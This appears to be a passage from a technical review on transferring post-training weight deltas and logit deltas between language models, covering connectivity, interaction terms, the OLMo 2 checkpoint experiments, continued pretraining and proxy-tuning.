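Cao and colleagues predict the transferred model's score by adding the source's gain to the target's base score, which amounts to setting the interaction term to zero. Benchmark scores are not smooth functions of the weights, but the same subtraction measures how far they are from additive. In Lin and colleagues' transfers, the interaction was −0.9 points for the Llama 3.0 delta on MATH and −5.8 for the Llama 3.1 delta on GPQA.

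The same expansion gives the loss on a straight line. Between two models that differ by d, the excess over the weighted average of the end losses is about −½α(1−α)dᵀHd, so a barrier appears when the loss curves downward along d. For the line between P and T, d is δ − τ, and

dᵀHd = δᵀHδ + τᵀHτ − 2δᵀHτ

The interaction term is only one of three parts. If it is large and positive, it can produce a barrier, but the other two parts can mask its effect, as they do in the example.

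### Connectivity and transfer in further-pretrained models

Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023) measured both properties on the same models in *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*. They started from RoBERTa-Base, a 2019 language model that classifies text but isn't built to generate it. They continued its pretraining on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order, for 12,500 steps each. They also pretrained another RoBERTa-Base from scratch for comparison.

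To test connectivity, they trained the original and the further-pretrained model separately on ChemProt, a classification task about chemicals and proteins, and evaluated 25 mixtures of the two models' weights. Performance dipped slightly at the midpoint, and the dip hardly changed as biomedical pretraining went from 2,500 to 12,500 steps. Performance fell sharply in the middle between the original model and the one pretrained from scratch. This is direct evidence that continued pretraining preserves linear connectivity and that a separate pretraining run without matching of units doesn't.

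To test transfer, they added the weight changes learned on the original model to the further-pretrained one. Performance dropped quickly over the first steps of biomedical pretraining, then leveled off well above that of the further-pretrained model alone. Connectivity, by contrast, stayed about the same over the steps at which they measured it.

The two tests don't contradict each other, because they involve different models. The connectivity test ends at T + τ′, where τ′ is a new set of changes learned on the target itself, while transfer uses T + τ. A model that is easy to reach from P by training on the task need not be the one produced by adding τ without training. Qin and colleagues therefore concluded from connectivity only that the old changes should make a good starting point for training the upgraded model. They attributed the success of direct addition partly to similar behavior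 in corresponding attention heads (the components that determine which other tokens in the text to draw on) in the old and new models.

Connectivity and transfer did improve together in one comparison. Both were better for the model trained on all four domains, ending with news, than for the one that stopped after the Amazon reviews, even though the first had trained for longer. Qin and colleagues suggest that this is because news is the closest of the four domains to RoBERTa's original pretraining data. Distance in training steps alone is therefore a poor guide to either property. However, the experiments use a small classifier and changes for narrow tasks, so they show that connectivity and transfer can diverge, but not how much they diverge in chat models.

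### When outputs are nearly linear in the weights

If f were exactly linear in the weights, H would be zero and every delta would transfer perfectly. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuned models come close to this. In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) took models that others had fine-tuned from one checkpoint on different tasks and mixed their weights in pairs. At each layer, the mixed model's activations were nearly equal, in direction and length, to the same mixture of the two original models' activations. This property, cross-task linearity, held even though the models were not linearly connected in loss, which is expected when each is good at a different task.

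Cross-task linearity gives another route to additivity. The two diagonals of a parallelogram cross at their midpoints, so one and the same model lies halfway between P and T and halfway between B and T + τ. If its activations are the average of the activations at both pairs of corners, then

f(T + τ) − f(T) ≈ f(P) − f(B)

for the activations f at that layer, which is exactly what transfer needs. But linearity has to hold on both diagonals, including the one that ends at the transferred model. Testing only the line between P and T is not enough.

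Zhou, Chen and colleagues also tested sums of task vectors, which is closer to transfer. The activations of a model with two task vectors added at strength λ matched the average of the activations of two models, each with one of those vectors added at strength 2λ. However, they used λ = 0.4, while full transfer adds both changes at strength 1, where the higher-order terms matter more. Their theoretical result has the same form as the bound on the interaction term: the departure from linearity is at most α(1−α)/2 times the largest curvature times the squared distance between the two models, plus higher-order terms. Longer pretraining and fine-tuning tasks that resembled the pretraining task made the activations more linear, while the length of fine-tuning mattered less. They tested vision models and T5, and left large language models to later work.

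A more direct way to remove the interaction term is to make the model linear. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) replaced CLIP with its first-order approximation around the pretrained weights B:

f_lin(B + τ) = f(B) + gᵀτ

The approximation is a complicated function of the input image but a linear function of τ, so each delta's effect on the output doesn't depend on the others. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned models of several sizes on eight image-classification tasks and added all eight deltas to the pretrained model. They repeated the addition in the linearized model, once with these ordinary deltas and once with new ones trained on the linearized model itself. The table gives the average accuracy over the eight tasks and, in parentheses, the accuracy relative to models fine-tuned separately on each task.

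| Deltas and model | Smaller model (ViT-B/32) | Larger model (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|
| No deltas | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary deltas, ordinary model | 71.4% (76.5%) | 85.1% (88.8%) |
| Ordinary deltas, linearized model | 57.1% (81.9%) | 75.2% (90.0%) |
| Deltas trained on the linearized model | 76.5% (85.4%) | 88.5% (93.5%) |

Linearizing the model after ordinary fine-tuning lost much of the benefit of the training, so the fine-tuned models had been using their nonlinearity. It did reduce interference between the deltas, and fine-tuning the linearized model from the start gave both good accuracy and deltas that added well. The improvement over ordinary deltas was 5.1 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger.

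The same paper shows that pretraining makes adding deltas possible. When fine-tuning started from random weights, the smaller model averaged 48.5% on single tasks, but adding all eight deltas gave 5.5%, about the random model's score before fine-tuning. All eight deltas started from the same random weights, so their positions matched, but a shared starting point alone was not enough for addition to work.

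Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain ordinary task arithmetic by weight disentanglement, meaning that each delta changes the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs. This can hold without linearity. It fits deltas for tasks with distinct inputs, such as house numbers and satellite photographs, but it is a less promising explanation for chat models. Post-training changes the response to almost any prompt, and further pretraining can affect the same prompts, so the two changes don't apply to separate inputs. If they add well, low curvature in the directions of the two deltas is a more likely reason.

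The best evidence on linearity in large language models comes from Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and 13B on mathematics, coding and translation, then added fractions of each delta and measured whether the outputs changed in proportion. The whole models were clearly nonlinear. Individual layers, attention blocks and feed-forward blocks were close to linear when given the same input before and after the change. This suggests that much of the nonlinearity comes from stacking, since a changed layer alters the inputs of every layer above it. A delta can therefore act almost linearly within each layer and still have an interaction term for the whole network.

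### Low-loss paths between base and post-trained Qwen models

In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) make the clearest case that connectivity explains transfer. Their method, ADAPT, makes smaller versions of post-trained models. They removed every other layer from the base model Qwen3-4B but kept the last, then trained this smaller model, the student, to imitate the original on general text and worked mathematics. The resulting change in the student's weights is the distillation delta. They then removed the same layers from post-trained versions of Qwen3-4B and added the distillation delta to each, without further training.

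This is also a transfer of a post-training delta. Let S be the base student before distillation, S + d the same student afterward, and S + p the student cut from a post-trained model, where p is the post-training delta of the remaining layers. ADAPT produces S + p + d, which is also the result of adding p to S + d, a base model that has trained further. The interaction term pᵀHd is the same in either description.

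On mathematics, adding the delta worked about as well as distilling each Qwen variant separately. It did slightly worse on tests of instruction following and general knowledge, mostly for variants that write out their reasoning before answering. Much of that loss came from formatting. The base student had never been trained to use the markers that separate reasoning from the answer, and the instruction-following test grades only the text after them.

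Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues then evaluated mixtures of base and post-trained models, both at full size and after distillation. They found no sharp barrier on the Pile, a large collection of general text. The loss rose toward the post-trained end, as expected, since the Pile resembles pretraining data. They conclude that the distillation delta operates within a connected region shared by base and post-trained models, and that this explains why the addition works.

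The paths they measured have the same limitation as those in *Recyclable Tuning*, because none of them includes the transferred model. In another experiment, they mapped performance over the plane through the distilled base student, the distilled instruct student and the transferred student. The transferred student was in a high-performing region connected to the other two. This confirms that the transfer worked and shows how nearby models perform, but it doesn't show that a low barrier between the other models would have predicted the success.

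A second measurement is more relevant to the interaction term. For seven post-trained models, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues distilled the student directly and measured the cosine similarity between its delta and the delta from the base student.

| Post-trained model | Cosine similarity of the two deltas |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0.73 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.73 |
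| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.30 |

Transfer was reliable for the instruct and hybrid models at the top, partly reliable for the two thinking models, and unreliable for Llama. The deltas differed in length by at most 8%, so only their direction distinguishes the models.

The expansion suggests why direction should matter. If two starting points differ by p, their gradients differ by about Hp. When Hp is large, training moves the two models in different directions, and the interaction term pᵀHd is likely to be large too. However, the distillation runs also imitated different teachers, which would make the deltas point in different directions even without curvature. The result is also a correlation over only seven models, and formatting errors caused some of the middle group's trouble. Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues partly acknowledge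 these limits by calling the result preliminary. The cosine is of little use for predicting transfer, since computing it requires the training run that transfer is meant to avoid. Llama's low value doesn't conflict with the successful transfers between Llama 3.0 and 3.1, because removing half the layers changes a model in a very different way from an update by its developer.

Other claims for connectivity rest on less direct evidence. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between linearly connected models, but they infer connectivity from how well deltas transferred between OLMo 2 checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) argues that fine-tuned checkpoints are promising candidates for mixing because they share a long period of pretraining and differ only by a final update, though this shared history does not guarantee that any particular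 pair will mix safely.

### What predicts a successful merge

Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues point out that model merging has the same unsolved problem. Merging adds several deltas to their shared base model, so two merged deltas form the same parallelogram as τ and δ. Researchers disagree about whether a merge's success depends on the individual deltas or on their combination.

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, define a mergeability score for how well a delta's effect survives merging with other deltas. They find evidence that mergeability is a property of the delta itself, not of the set it merges with. Deltas were more robust for examples and tasks that the base model already handled better. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that mergeability depends on which models are merged. It uses 28 measurements on a pair of vision models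 to predict how well they will merge, and its predictions correlate with actual success at 0.45 to 0.70 across five merging methods. The useful measurements differ by method, but gradient-based ones, such as the distance between the two models' gradients, are the most consistent. Training models to have similar gradients also improved the merged result for most methods.

The interaction term δᵀHτ could reconcile these findings, though neither paper measures it. It is the dot product of the partner δ with Hτ, whose length depends only on the delta τ and the base model. If Hτ is short, the delta will interact weakly with any partner of moderate size, which would look like an intrinsic property of the delta. If Hτ is long, the outcome depends on whether δ points along it, which is a property of the pair. On this reading, a delta that merges well with many others should also transfer well to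 many further-trained bases, but nobody appears to have tested this for post-training deltas.

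## How far continued pretraining can move a model before an old delta fails

Continued pretraining moves a base model's weights away from the ones an old delta started from. This base drift preserves the lineage but lengthens δ, so the interaction term can grow. The one experiment that tests an old delta across a whole pretraining run found that its effect collapsed suddenly, and several others found hardly any loss. Neither result matches the gradual decline one would expect as the target moves away.

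### Five checkpoints from one pretraining run

Lin and colleagues used OLMo 2 7B because its developer published checkpoints from throughout pretraining, which had two stages. Stage 1 used general web text. The much shorter stage 2 used higher-quality web text and specialized data meant to improve the model's science and mathematics. The researchers took three checkpoints from stage 1 (after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps) and two from stage 2 (after 6,000 and 12,000 steps). They fine-tuned each one on the same 220,000 math examples from the Tülu 3 data, then added each resulting delta to the other four checkpoints without further training.

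The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the test of school word problems. The bold diagonal holds the scores from direct fine-tuning.

| Delta added | Checkpoint 1 (300K steps) | Checkpoint 2 (600K) | Checkpoint 3 (929K, end of stage 1) | Checkpoint 4 (6K steps of stage 2) | Checkpoint 5 (12K, end of stage 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Delta 1 | **45.1** | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
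| Delta 2 | 19.0 | **50.7** | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Delta 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | **60.4** | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Delta 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | **75.7** | 77.1 |
| Delta 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | **75.5** |

The last column shows the whole range of outcomes. Checkpoint 5 scores 65.5 alone and 75.5 after its own fine-tuning. Delta 4, learned 6,000 steps earlier, takes it to 77.1, which is slightly better than direct fine-tuning. Delta 3 gives 70.3, about half the gap. Deltas 2 and 1 bring the score down to 17.3 and 19.6, far below what the checkpoint scores if left alone. (The text of the Lin and colleagues preprint gives 10.6 for delta 1, but its table has 19.6, which also fits the gain they report from further training.)

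The additive rule of Cao and colleagues predicts a target's score by adding the source's gain to the target's base score. Delta 1 had raised its own checkpoint's score by 31.9 points, so the rule predicts 97.4 for checkpoint 5. That prediction is off by 78 points, a much larger error than between Llama 3.0 and 3.1.

Lin's team sorts the checkpoints into two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5. Transfer works well between checkpoints 4 and 5, recovering 116% of the gap in one direction and 75% in the other. Among the first three, every delta raises the GSM8K score. Delta 2 recovers 43% of the gap on checkpoint 3, and the other five combinations recover between 3% and 23%. Deltas 4 and 5 slightly lower the early checkpoints' scores. Delta 3 is the only early delta that helps the late checkpoints on this test.

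The early group looks even weaker on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Every transferred delta lowers the scores of checkpoints 1 and 2, including deltas from within the group. Checkpoint 1 falls from 14.6 to about 8 with any transferred delta, and even direct fine-tuning lowers it to 13.4. The late pair behaves as before, with delta 4 raising checkpoint 5 from 16.6 to 34.2, compared with 33.0 for direct fine-tuning. Deltas 1 and 2 lower checkpoint 5 by only one or two points here, probably because its score was already low.

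### Distance, data or strength

Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to how close the models are in weight space. But they did not measure distances between the checkpoints or loss barriers, and they list the effect of weight movement as an open question.

The distance between checkpoints probably matters, since the best transfers are between checkpoints 4 and 5, which are only 6,000 steps apart. But the number of steps doesn't explain the pattern. Delta 2 raises checkpoint 3's score by 15.4 points after 329,000 steps of further pretraining. After another 6,000 steps, on the stage 2 data, the same delta lowers the score by 38.6 points. Either those 6,000 steps moved the weights unusually far, or they moved them in a direction that conflicts with the delta.

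Distance in weights can't fully explain the results either, because where a delta was learned also matters. The distance between checkpoints 3 and 4 is the same in both directions, yet delta 3 recovers 37% of the gap on checkpoint 4, while delta 4 lowers checkpoint 3's score by 1.8 points. The two deltas differ because they came from fine-tuning different models.

The change of data fits the boundary between the groups. In its first 6,000 steps, stage 2 raised the base model's GSM8K score from 24.4 to 64.5, more than fine-tuning on 220,000 math examples had done for checkpoint 3. Pretraining and fine-tuning were therefore teaching overlapping skills. An old math delta could repeat or conflict with changes already in the base model, as in the earlier example where the delta overshoots. In the opposite direction, deltas 4 and 5 may refine skills that the early checkpoints lack.

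Lin's team also argues that a target needs a certain level of ability before it can use a transferred delta. The best transfer does recover more of the gap on each successive checkpoint: 18%, 23%, 43%, 75% and 116%. But the two strongest targets also have the closest partner, and deltas 1 and 2 still hurt them. A strong model can lose more points, so the same disturbance would look worse on checkpoint 5 than on checkpoint 1.

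The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the five checkpoints come from a single run in which distance, data and ability change together. Training checkpoint 3 on ordinary web text for as many steps as stage 2 lasted would separate the effect of further training from the effect of changing the data. The distances could be measured without further training, since the checkpoints are public.

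The matrix also covers only one kind of fine-tuning, mathematics, the subject that stage 2 changed most. A broader test in the appendix adds the delta from OLMo 2 7B's complete post-training, including preference optimization and reinforcement learning, to earlier checkpoints. The table gives the results on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and on GSM8K. The gains are calculated from the scores.

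| Target | IFEval before and after | Gain | GSM8K before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "M0", apparently from the start of pretraining | 12.2 → 13.3 | +1.1 | 2.5 → 2.0 | −0.5 |
| End of stage 1 | 15.7 → 68.3 | +52.6 | 24.4 → 40.2 | +15.8 |
| Stage 2, 7,000 steps | 16.1 → 72.1 | +56.0 | 63.7 → 82.8 | +19.1 |
| Released base model (the delta's own) | 23.0 → 75.6 | +52.6 | 67.2 → 85.3 | +18.1 |

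On instruction following, the delta has the same effect at the end of stage 1 as on its own base, even though all of stage 2 lies between them. It also keeps most of its effect on GSM8K, where the math-only delta 5 did not improve the same checkpoint. The effect of the stage boundary on transfer therefore depends on what the delta contains. Part of the GSM8K gain may come from a change in how the model answers. In the Llama experiments, adding a delta made the base model write out its solutions step by step, which would carry over more easily than skill at arithmetic.

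The earliest model scores 25.0 on MMLU, the level of random guessing. Adding the delta lowers its score to 1.4, presumably because it stops giving answers that the grader can read. If this checkpoint is the start of the run, it shares its random initial weights with the released model, which again suggests that a shared random start isn't enough for the delta to transfer.

### Fine-tuning after a bad transfer

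A low score after adding a delta doesn't mean the model has lost the abilities it had. Lin and colleagues took each model they had made by adding a delta, fine-tuned it on the same math data, and compared it with the target model fine-tuned directly. The comparison includes GSM8K scores for checkpoint 5.

| Delta added to checkpoint 5 | After the addition | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
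| None | 65.5 | 75.5 |
| Delta 1 | 19.6 | 78.6 |
| Delta 2 | 17.3 | 78.7 |
| Delta 3 | 70.3 | 77.1 |
| Delta 4 | 77.1 | 77.0 |

The two worst starting points gave the two best final scores. The same fine-tuning brings checkpoint 3, which never saw the stage 2 data, to only 60.4. So the model that rose from 19.6 to 78.6 must have kept much of what it learned in stage 2. The old delta had disrupted the model's use of its mathematical skill without erasing it.

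The effect extends beyond checkpoint 5. In 19 of the 20 combinations, adding a delta before fine-tuning gave a higher GSM8K score than fine-tuning alone. Delta 4 lowered checkpoint 2's score from 19.4 to 18.0, but after fine-tuning the combined model reached 56.7, against 50.7 without the delta. The score right after adding a delta therefore poorly predicts how much the delta helps fine-tuning. This agrees with Qin and colleagues' conclusion for RoBERTa that old weight changes are a good starting point for training an upgraded model.

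The comparison isn't quite fair. A sum that is then fine-tuned has had two rounds of math training, one stored in the delta and one done on the target, while direct fine-tuning has only one, and there is no control with twice as much training. Differences of one or two points also mean little, because repeated runs vary. Checkpoint 5 with delta 3 and fine-tuning scores 78.8 in the Lin and colleagues preprint but 77.1 in the published version. Checkpoint 4 with delta 5 scores 76.2 in the preprint but 74.6 in the published version, where it is the only combination that did worse than direct fine-tuning. The gains of up to seven points for the early checkpoints are better evidence.

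It is also unclear whether the repair extends beyond mathematics. The published paper tests this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and reports that the transferred models generalize as well as directly fine-tuned ones. But checkpoint 5 scores 25.3% before any fine-tuning and 25.8% with delta 1 and fine-tuning. Both are about what guessing would score on questions with four answer options, so the model had little to lose on this test. The preprint adds two other sets of math word problems, on which checkpoint 5 with delta 4 and fine-tuning does about as well as with direct fine-tuning (46.4 against 48.5, and 82.1 against 81.8). But delta 4 had transferred well from the start, so these results don't show that a badly disrupted model recovers its other abilities.

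A developer who updates a model regularly can refresh the delta as the model drifts. Lin's team tried this by adding one checkpoint's delta to the next checkpoint, fine-tuning the result, and computing a new delta to carry forward. This scored 78.6 on checkpoint 5, compared with 77.0 for a delta taken directly from checkpoint 4 and 75.5 for no delta. On checkpoint 4 the two ways of using a delta scored almost the same, at 77.4 and 77.6. Errors therefore don't seem to build up over repeated updates, but each update needs another round of training.

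### Continued pretraining that did little harm

Most other studies measure drift in the setting where people want to use deltas. They take a released base model, continue its pretraining on new material, and add the delta from the original developer's post-training. The sum T + τ then equals P + δ, the old post-trained model plus the new pretraining change. Any loss relative to P can therefore be read as damage that δ did to the assistant.

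Cao and colleagues tested this with very little new text, a single invented biography of a neuroscientist called Dr. Fantasy. They continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 on the biography and added the existing post-training delta. They then asked 60 questions about it, and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct judged the answers. The resulting 8B and 70B models each answered 76.7% correctly, while the ordinary instruct models scored zero. The experiment is a small-scale version of training a base model on synthetic documents and then adding existing post-training.

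Most of the assistant's abilities survived too, but the smaller model lost more.

| Benchmark | 8B Instruct | 8B continued + delta | 70B Instruct | 70B continued + delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 71.5 | 73.9 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.4 | 69.3 | 83.4 | 82.6 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 84.4 | 83.0 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| MGSM (word problems in several languages) | 68.8 | 61.6 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
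| HumanEval (short programs) | 69.5 | 60.4 | 80.5 | 79.3 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 67.9 | 56.5 | 75.7 | 71.3 |
| Questions on the new document | 0.0 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 76.7 |

The 8B model's score fell by 11.4 points on function calling and 9.1 on HumanEval, but rose by a point on MBPP EvalPlus, another programming test. Cao's team suggests that the drops may come from imperfect transfer, variation in the evaluation, or the lack of a final phase with a falling learning rate. They don't report scores for the continued base model without the delta, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the base model forgetting and how much from its interaction with the delta.

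There was very little new training. At 8B it was 125 steps on sequences of 512 tokens with eight GPUs. If each GPU processed one sequence per step, the run covered about half a million tokens, probably in hundreds of passes over the same short document. Such repetition may do more harm per token than ordinary pretraining on varied text.

In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, researchers at Samsung tested a more realistic amount. They collected about two million news articles published between December 2023 and September 2024 and continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on 100 million, 500 million or one billion tokens of them. They then added Llama 3's own instruct delta. For comparison, they continued training the instruct model on the same articles. The table gives the average over their 16 measures, with the gain from the delta calculated from the unrounded averages.

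| New tokens | Base alone | Base + old delta | Gain from the delta | Instruct model trained on the same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.6 | 62.9 | +11.3 | 62.9 |
| 100 million | 50.9 | 63.1 | +12.1 | 60.3 |
| 500 million | 51.2 | 63.3 | +12.1 | 59.4 |
| 1 billion | 51.4 | 63.1 | +11.7 | 58.0 |

After the base model was trained on a billion new tokens of news, the old delta worked as well as it had on the original base. Training the instruct model on the same news made it steadily worse. On the strictest IFEval measure, the instruct model fell from 35.3 to 22.6, while the updated base with the delta scored 37.5.

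Both procedures end with the original instruct model plus a change learned from the news, so the difference in results must come from that change. When the instruct model trains on news, the gradients can directly weaken its habits as an assistant, because news articles don't look like answers to a user. The base model has no such habits to unlearn, and nothing in its training specifically counteracts the delta. This would explain the results, though the Samsung team didn't compare the two changes.

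One clear loss, on GSM8K, is not visible in the averages. GSM8K has a lenient grader and a strict one, which accepts only answers in a prescribed form. After a billion tokens, the base with the delta scored 73.2 on the lenient measure, against 75.1 for the original instruct model, but 49.5 against 75.0 on the strict one. The strict score was already down to 46.9 after 100 million tokens, and the loss did not grow steadily with more text. Without the delta, the continued base model also lost points on the strict measure, falling from 49.2 to 34.0 after the first 100 million tokens. The news training therefore seems to have disturbed the form of the answers more than the arithmetic. The study includes no questions about the news, so it shows that the assistant's abilities survived the update but does not show whether the new knowledge did.

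The Samsung team also added the Llama 3 delta to DocChat, a version of Llama 3 8B that another developer had fine-tuned to answer questions about documents. The average rose from 57.5 to 62.1, and the Llama 3.1 delta brought it to 63.8. Again, the team did not test whether the model kept its skill with documents.

The results were much weaker for small Qwen models. Adding the Qwen 2.5 delta to the Qwen 2 base at 1.5 billion parameters raised the average from 48.1 to 48.5, while Qwen 2's own instruct model scores 49.7. Transfer in the opposite direction raised the average by only 0.1 point, compared with 2.4 for the official post-training. The paper attributes this mainly to model size. The two generations may also not share a lineage, or may have drifted too far apart, and we can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right. The gains from official post-training are also so small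 that there was little to transfer.

### New languages

A change of language is a larger shift in data than a year of English news, but Huang and colleagues' chat vector still worked after 3.1 billion tokens of pretraining on Traditional Chinese. With fine-tuning alone, their continued base model scored 6.13 out of ten, and adding the chat vector raised that to 7.37. LLaMA 2's chat model scored only 6.46 after the same Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning. As in the news experiment, continuing the base model and then adding the delta worked better than continuing the chat model.

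The method also worked on models that other developers had pretrained further. A Korean version of LLaMA 2 7B scored 6.08 with the chat vector and 4.15 with conventional fine-tuning. Breeze, a version of Mistral 7B with further pretraining in Traditional Chinese, scored 7.77 with Mistral's delta, against 7.34 for its developer's own instruct model. For Breeze, Huang's team used the delta at half strength and left out the embedding and output layers, because Breeze has a larger vocabulary.

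Adding the vector preserved most of the model's knowledge and much of its English ability. In a separate 7B experiment, the model with continued pretraining scored 25.9% on a Chinese knowledge test without the vector and 26.9% with it. On English questions, it scored 7.04 with the vector, compared with 7.91 for the original LLaMA 2 chat model. Conventional fine-tuning on Chinese data cut the English score to 1.64.

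The clearest failure was in the choice of language. With the full vector, the Traditional Chinese model answered 92.5% of a set of general questions in Chinese, but only 62.6% of a set of safety prompts. Another continued model, Chinese-LLaMA 13B, did worse, at 65.0% and 20.9%. The chat vector came from a model that learned to converse mainly in English, and adding it apparently transferred that habit. Halving the vector restored Chinese answers almost completely but weakened the model's ability to follow instructions. Fine-tuning on Chinese conversations and then adding half the vector avoided both problems. Chinese-LLaMA then answered every prompt in Chinese and scored 7.89, against 7.58 with fine-tuning alone.

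Averaged scores can miss this kind of failure because a grader that looks at several criteria at once may still give a high grade to a good answer in the wrong language. The delta still changed the model strongly, so the failure wasn't simply a loss of effect through drift. Part of the change had become unwanted because the new pretraining was meant to produce a model for Chinese speakers.

### The missing curve

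None of these studies plots the gap recovered against the number of new tokens or the distance between the weights, so they don't establish a decay law. The news experiment comes closest, and the gap recovered is flat across its three points. In RoBERTa, Qin and colleagues found a quick loss followed by a plateau. The only collapse is in the OLMo 2 matrix, which doesn't include the distances needed to put its results on the same scale as the others.

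Token count would be a poor measure of how far continued pretraining moves a model. Training on half a million tokens of one repeated document lowered Llama 3.1 8B's function-calling score by 11.4 points, while a billion tokens of varied news left Llama 3 8B's average score unchanged. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* that the best learning rate for acquiring new knowledge differed by about a factor of ten from the best one for preserving general abilities, so two developers who train on the same text could move a model by very different amounts. The length of δ would be a better measure, although the interaction term also depends on δ's direction.

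The same study suggests that ordinary updates change the base model little. Öncel and colleagues continued pretraining six models of one to eight billion parameters on educational web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff, using either 6 billion or 40 billion tokens. Every model's average accuracy over 13 general tasks stayed within one percentage point of the original base model's. One reason is that only 30 to 40 percent of the web addresses in these collections had never appeared in an earlier one, so such an update partly repeats the original pretraining, unlike the move to a new language or to the specialized data of OLMo 2's stage 2.

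A stable average can still hide many individual changes. On true-or-false questions about events before Llama 3.1 8B's cutoff, continued pretraining changed 8.2% of the model's answers from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong, a net change of only −0.3 points. The flat averages in the news experiment may hide similar changes, which matters for anyone who relies on a particular behavior rather than an overall score.

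Öncel's team repeated Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization on their continued versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, but did not transfer any deltas. They therefore have a score that the other studies lack, that of the target after the same post-training as the source. Adding the Tülu 3 delta from the original base to the continued models would give the gap recovered after 6 billion and 40 billion tokens, and comparing the weights would give the distance between the original and continued models. The team says it will release all the checkpoints once the paper is accepted.

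## Moving post-training through logits when architectures or tokenizers differ

Adding a weight delta requires that the source pair and the target have arrays of the same shapes. Llama 2 7B represents each token internally by 4,096 numbers and has 32 layers, while Llama 2 70B uses 8,192 numbers and 80 layers. Most positions in the larger model have no counterpart in the smaller one, so one cannot add a weight delta from the 7B model to the 70B model. Their outputs do correspond, because both models use the same vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each produces a list of 32,000 logits at every step, and a given place in the list stands for the same token in both. One can therefore add a logit delta from one model to the other's logits, however much the networks differ inside.

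### One step of logit arithmetic

Let s_T(v) be the target's logit for token v, and let s_P(v) and s_B(v) be the logits of a small post-trained model and its small base model. The new logit is

s_new(v) = s_T(v) + α[s_P(v) − s_B(v)]

where α sets the strength of the adjustment and is usually 1. All three models read the same text, including the tokens chosen so far.

To turn logits into probabilities, one raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. A logit is therefore the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, and the constants drop out:

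p_new(v) = p_T(v) · [p_P(v) / p_B(v)]^α / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all tokens. The formula multiplies the target's probability for each token by the small pair's probability ratio raised to the power α.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and only three tokens are possible. The probabilities below are invented, and α is 1.

| Next token | Large base (target) | Small base | Small post-trained | Ratio | Target × ratio | New probability |
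|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.900 | 0.70 |
| "Sydney" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.300 | 0.23 |
| "What" (starting another question) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1/7 | 0.086 | 0.07 |

The large base model favors the right city over the wrong one but would most likely continue with another question. The small post-trained model answers, but its most likely answer is Sydney, which is wrong. The small base model already preferred Sydney, so that preference cancels in the ratio and only the shift toward answering remains. With α at 0.5, the shift is weaker, and the new probabilities are 0.57, 0.19 and 0.25. With α at 2, the probability of "What" falls almost to zero.

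Errors that post-training adds or amplifies do not cancel. If post-training had raised the small model's probability of Sydney ten times as much as its probability of Canberra, the target would have answered Sydney.

### Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning

Researchers first used this formula to control the tone and toxicity of generated text. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, applied it to post-training and derived it from reinforcement learning. They treat post-training as a search for the distribution π over responses y to a prompt x that maximizes

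average reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_B)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far π has moved from the base model's distribution π_B, and β sets the penalty for moving. The solution is known:

π_P(y|x) = π_B(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

It follows that the logarithm of π_P/π_B is the reward, up to scale and a constant. Emulated fine-tuning applies the reward implied by the small pair of models to the large base model.

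The derivation fits any post-trained model, because one can always find a reward under which that model is the best solution. For the same reason, it can't show that post-training the large model would have produced the same reward as post-training the small one, which has to be tested empirically. Z(x) can't be computed because it sums over every possible response, so Mitchell and colleagues use an approximation that rescales the probabilities one token at a time. Each token is then chosen without considering the rewards of the tokens that could follow it.

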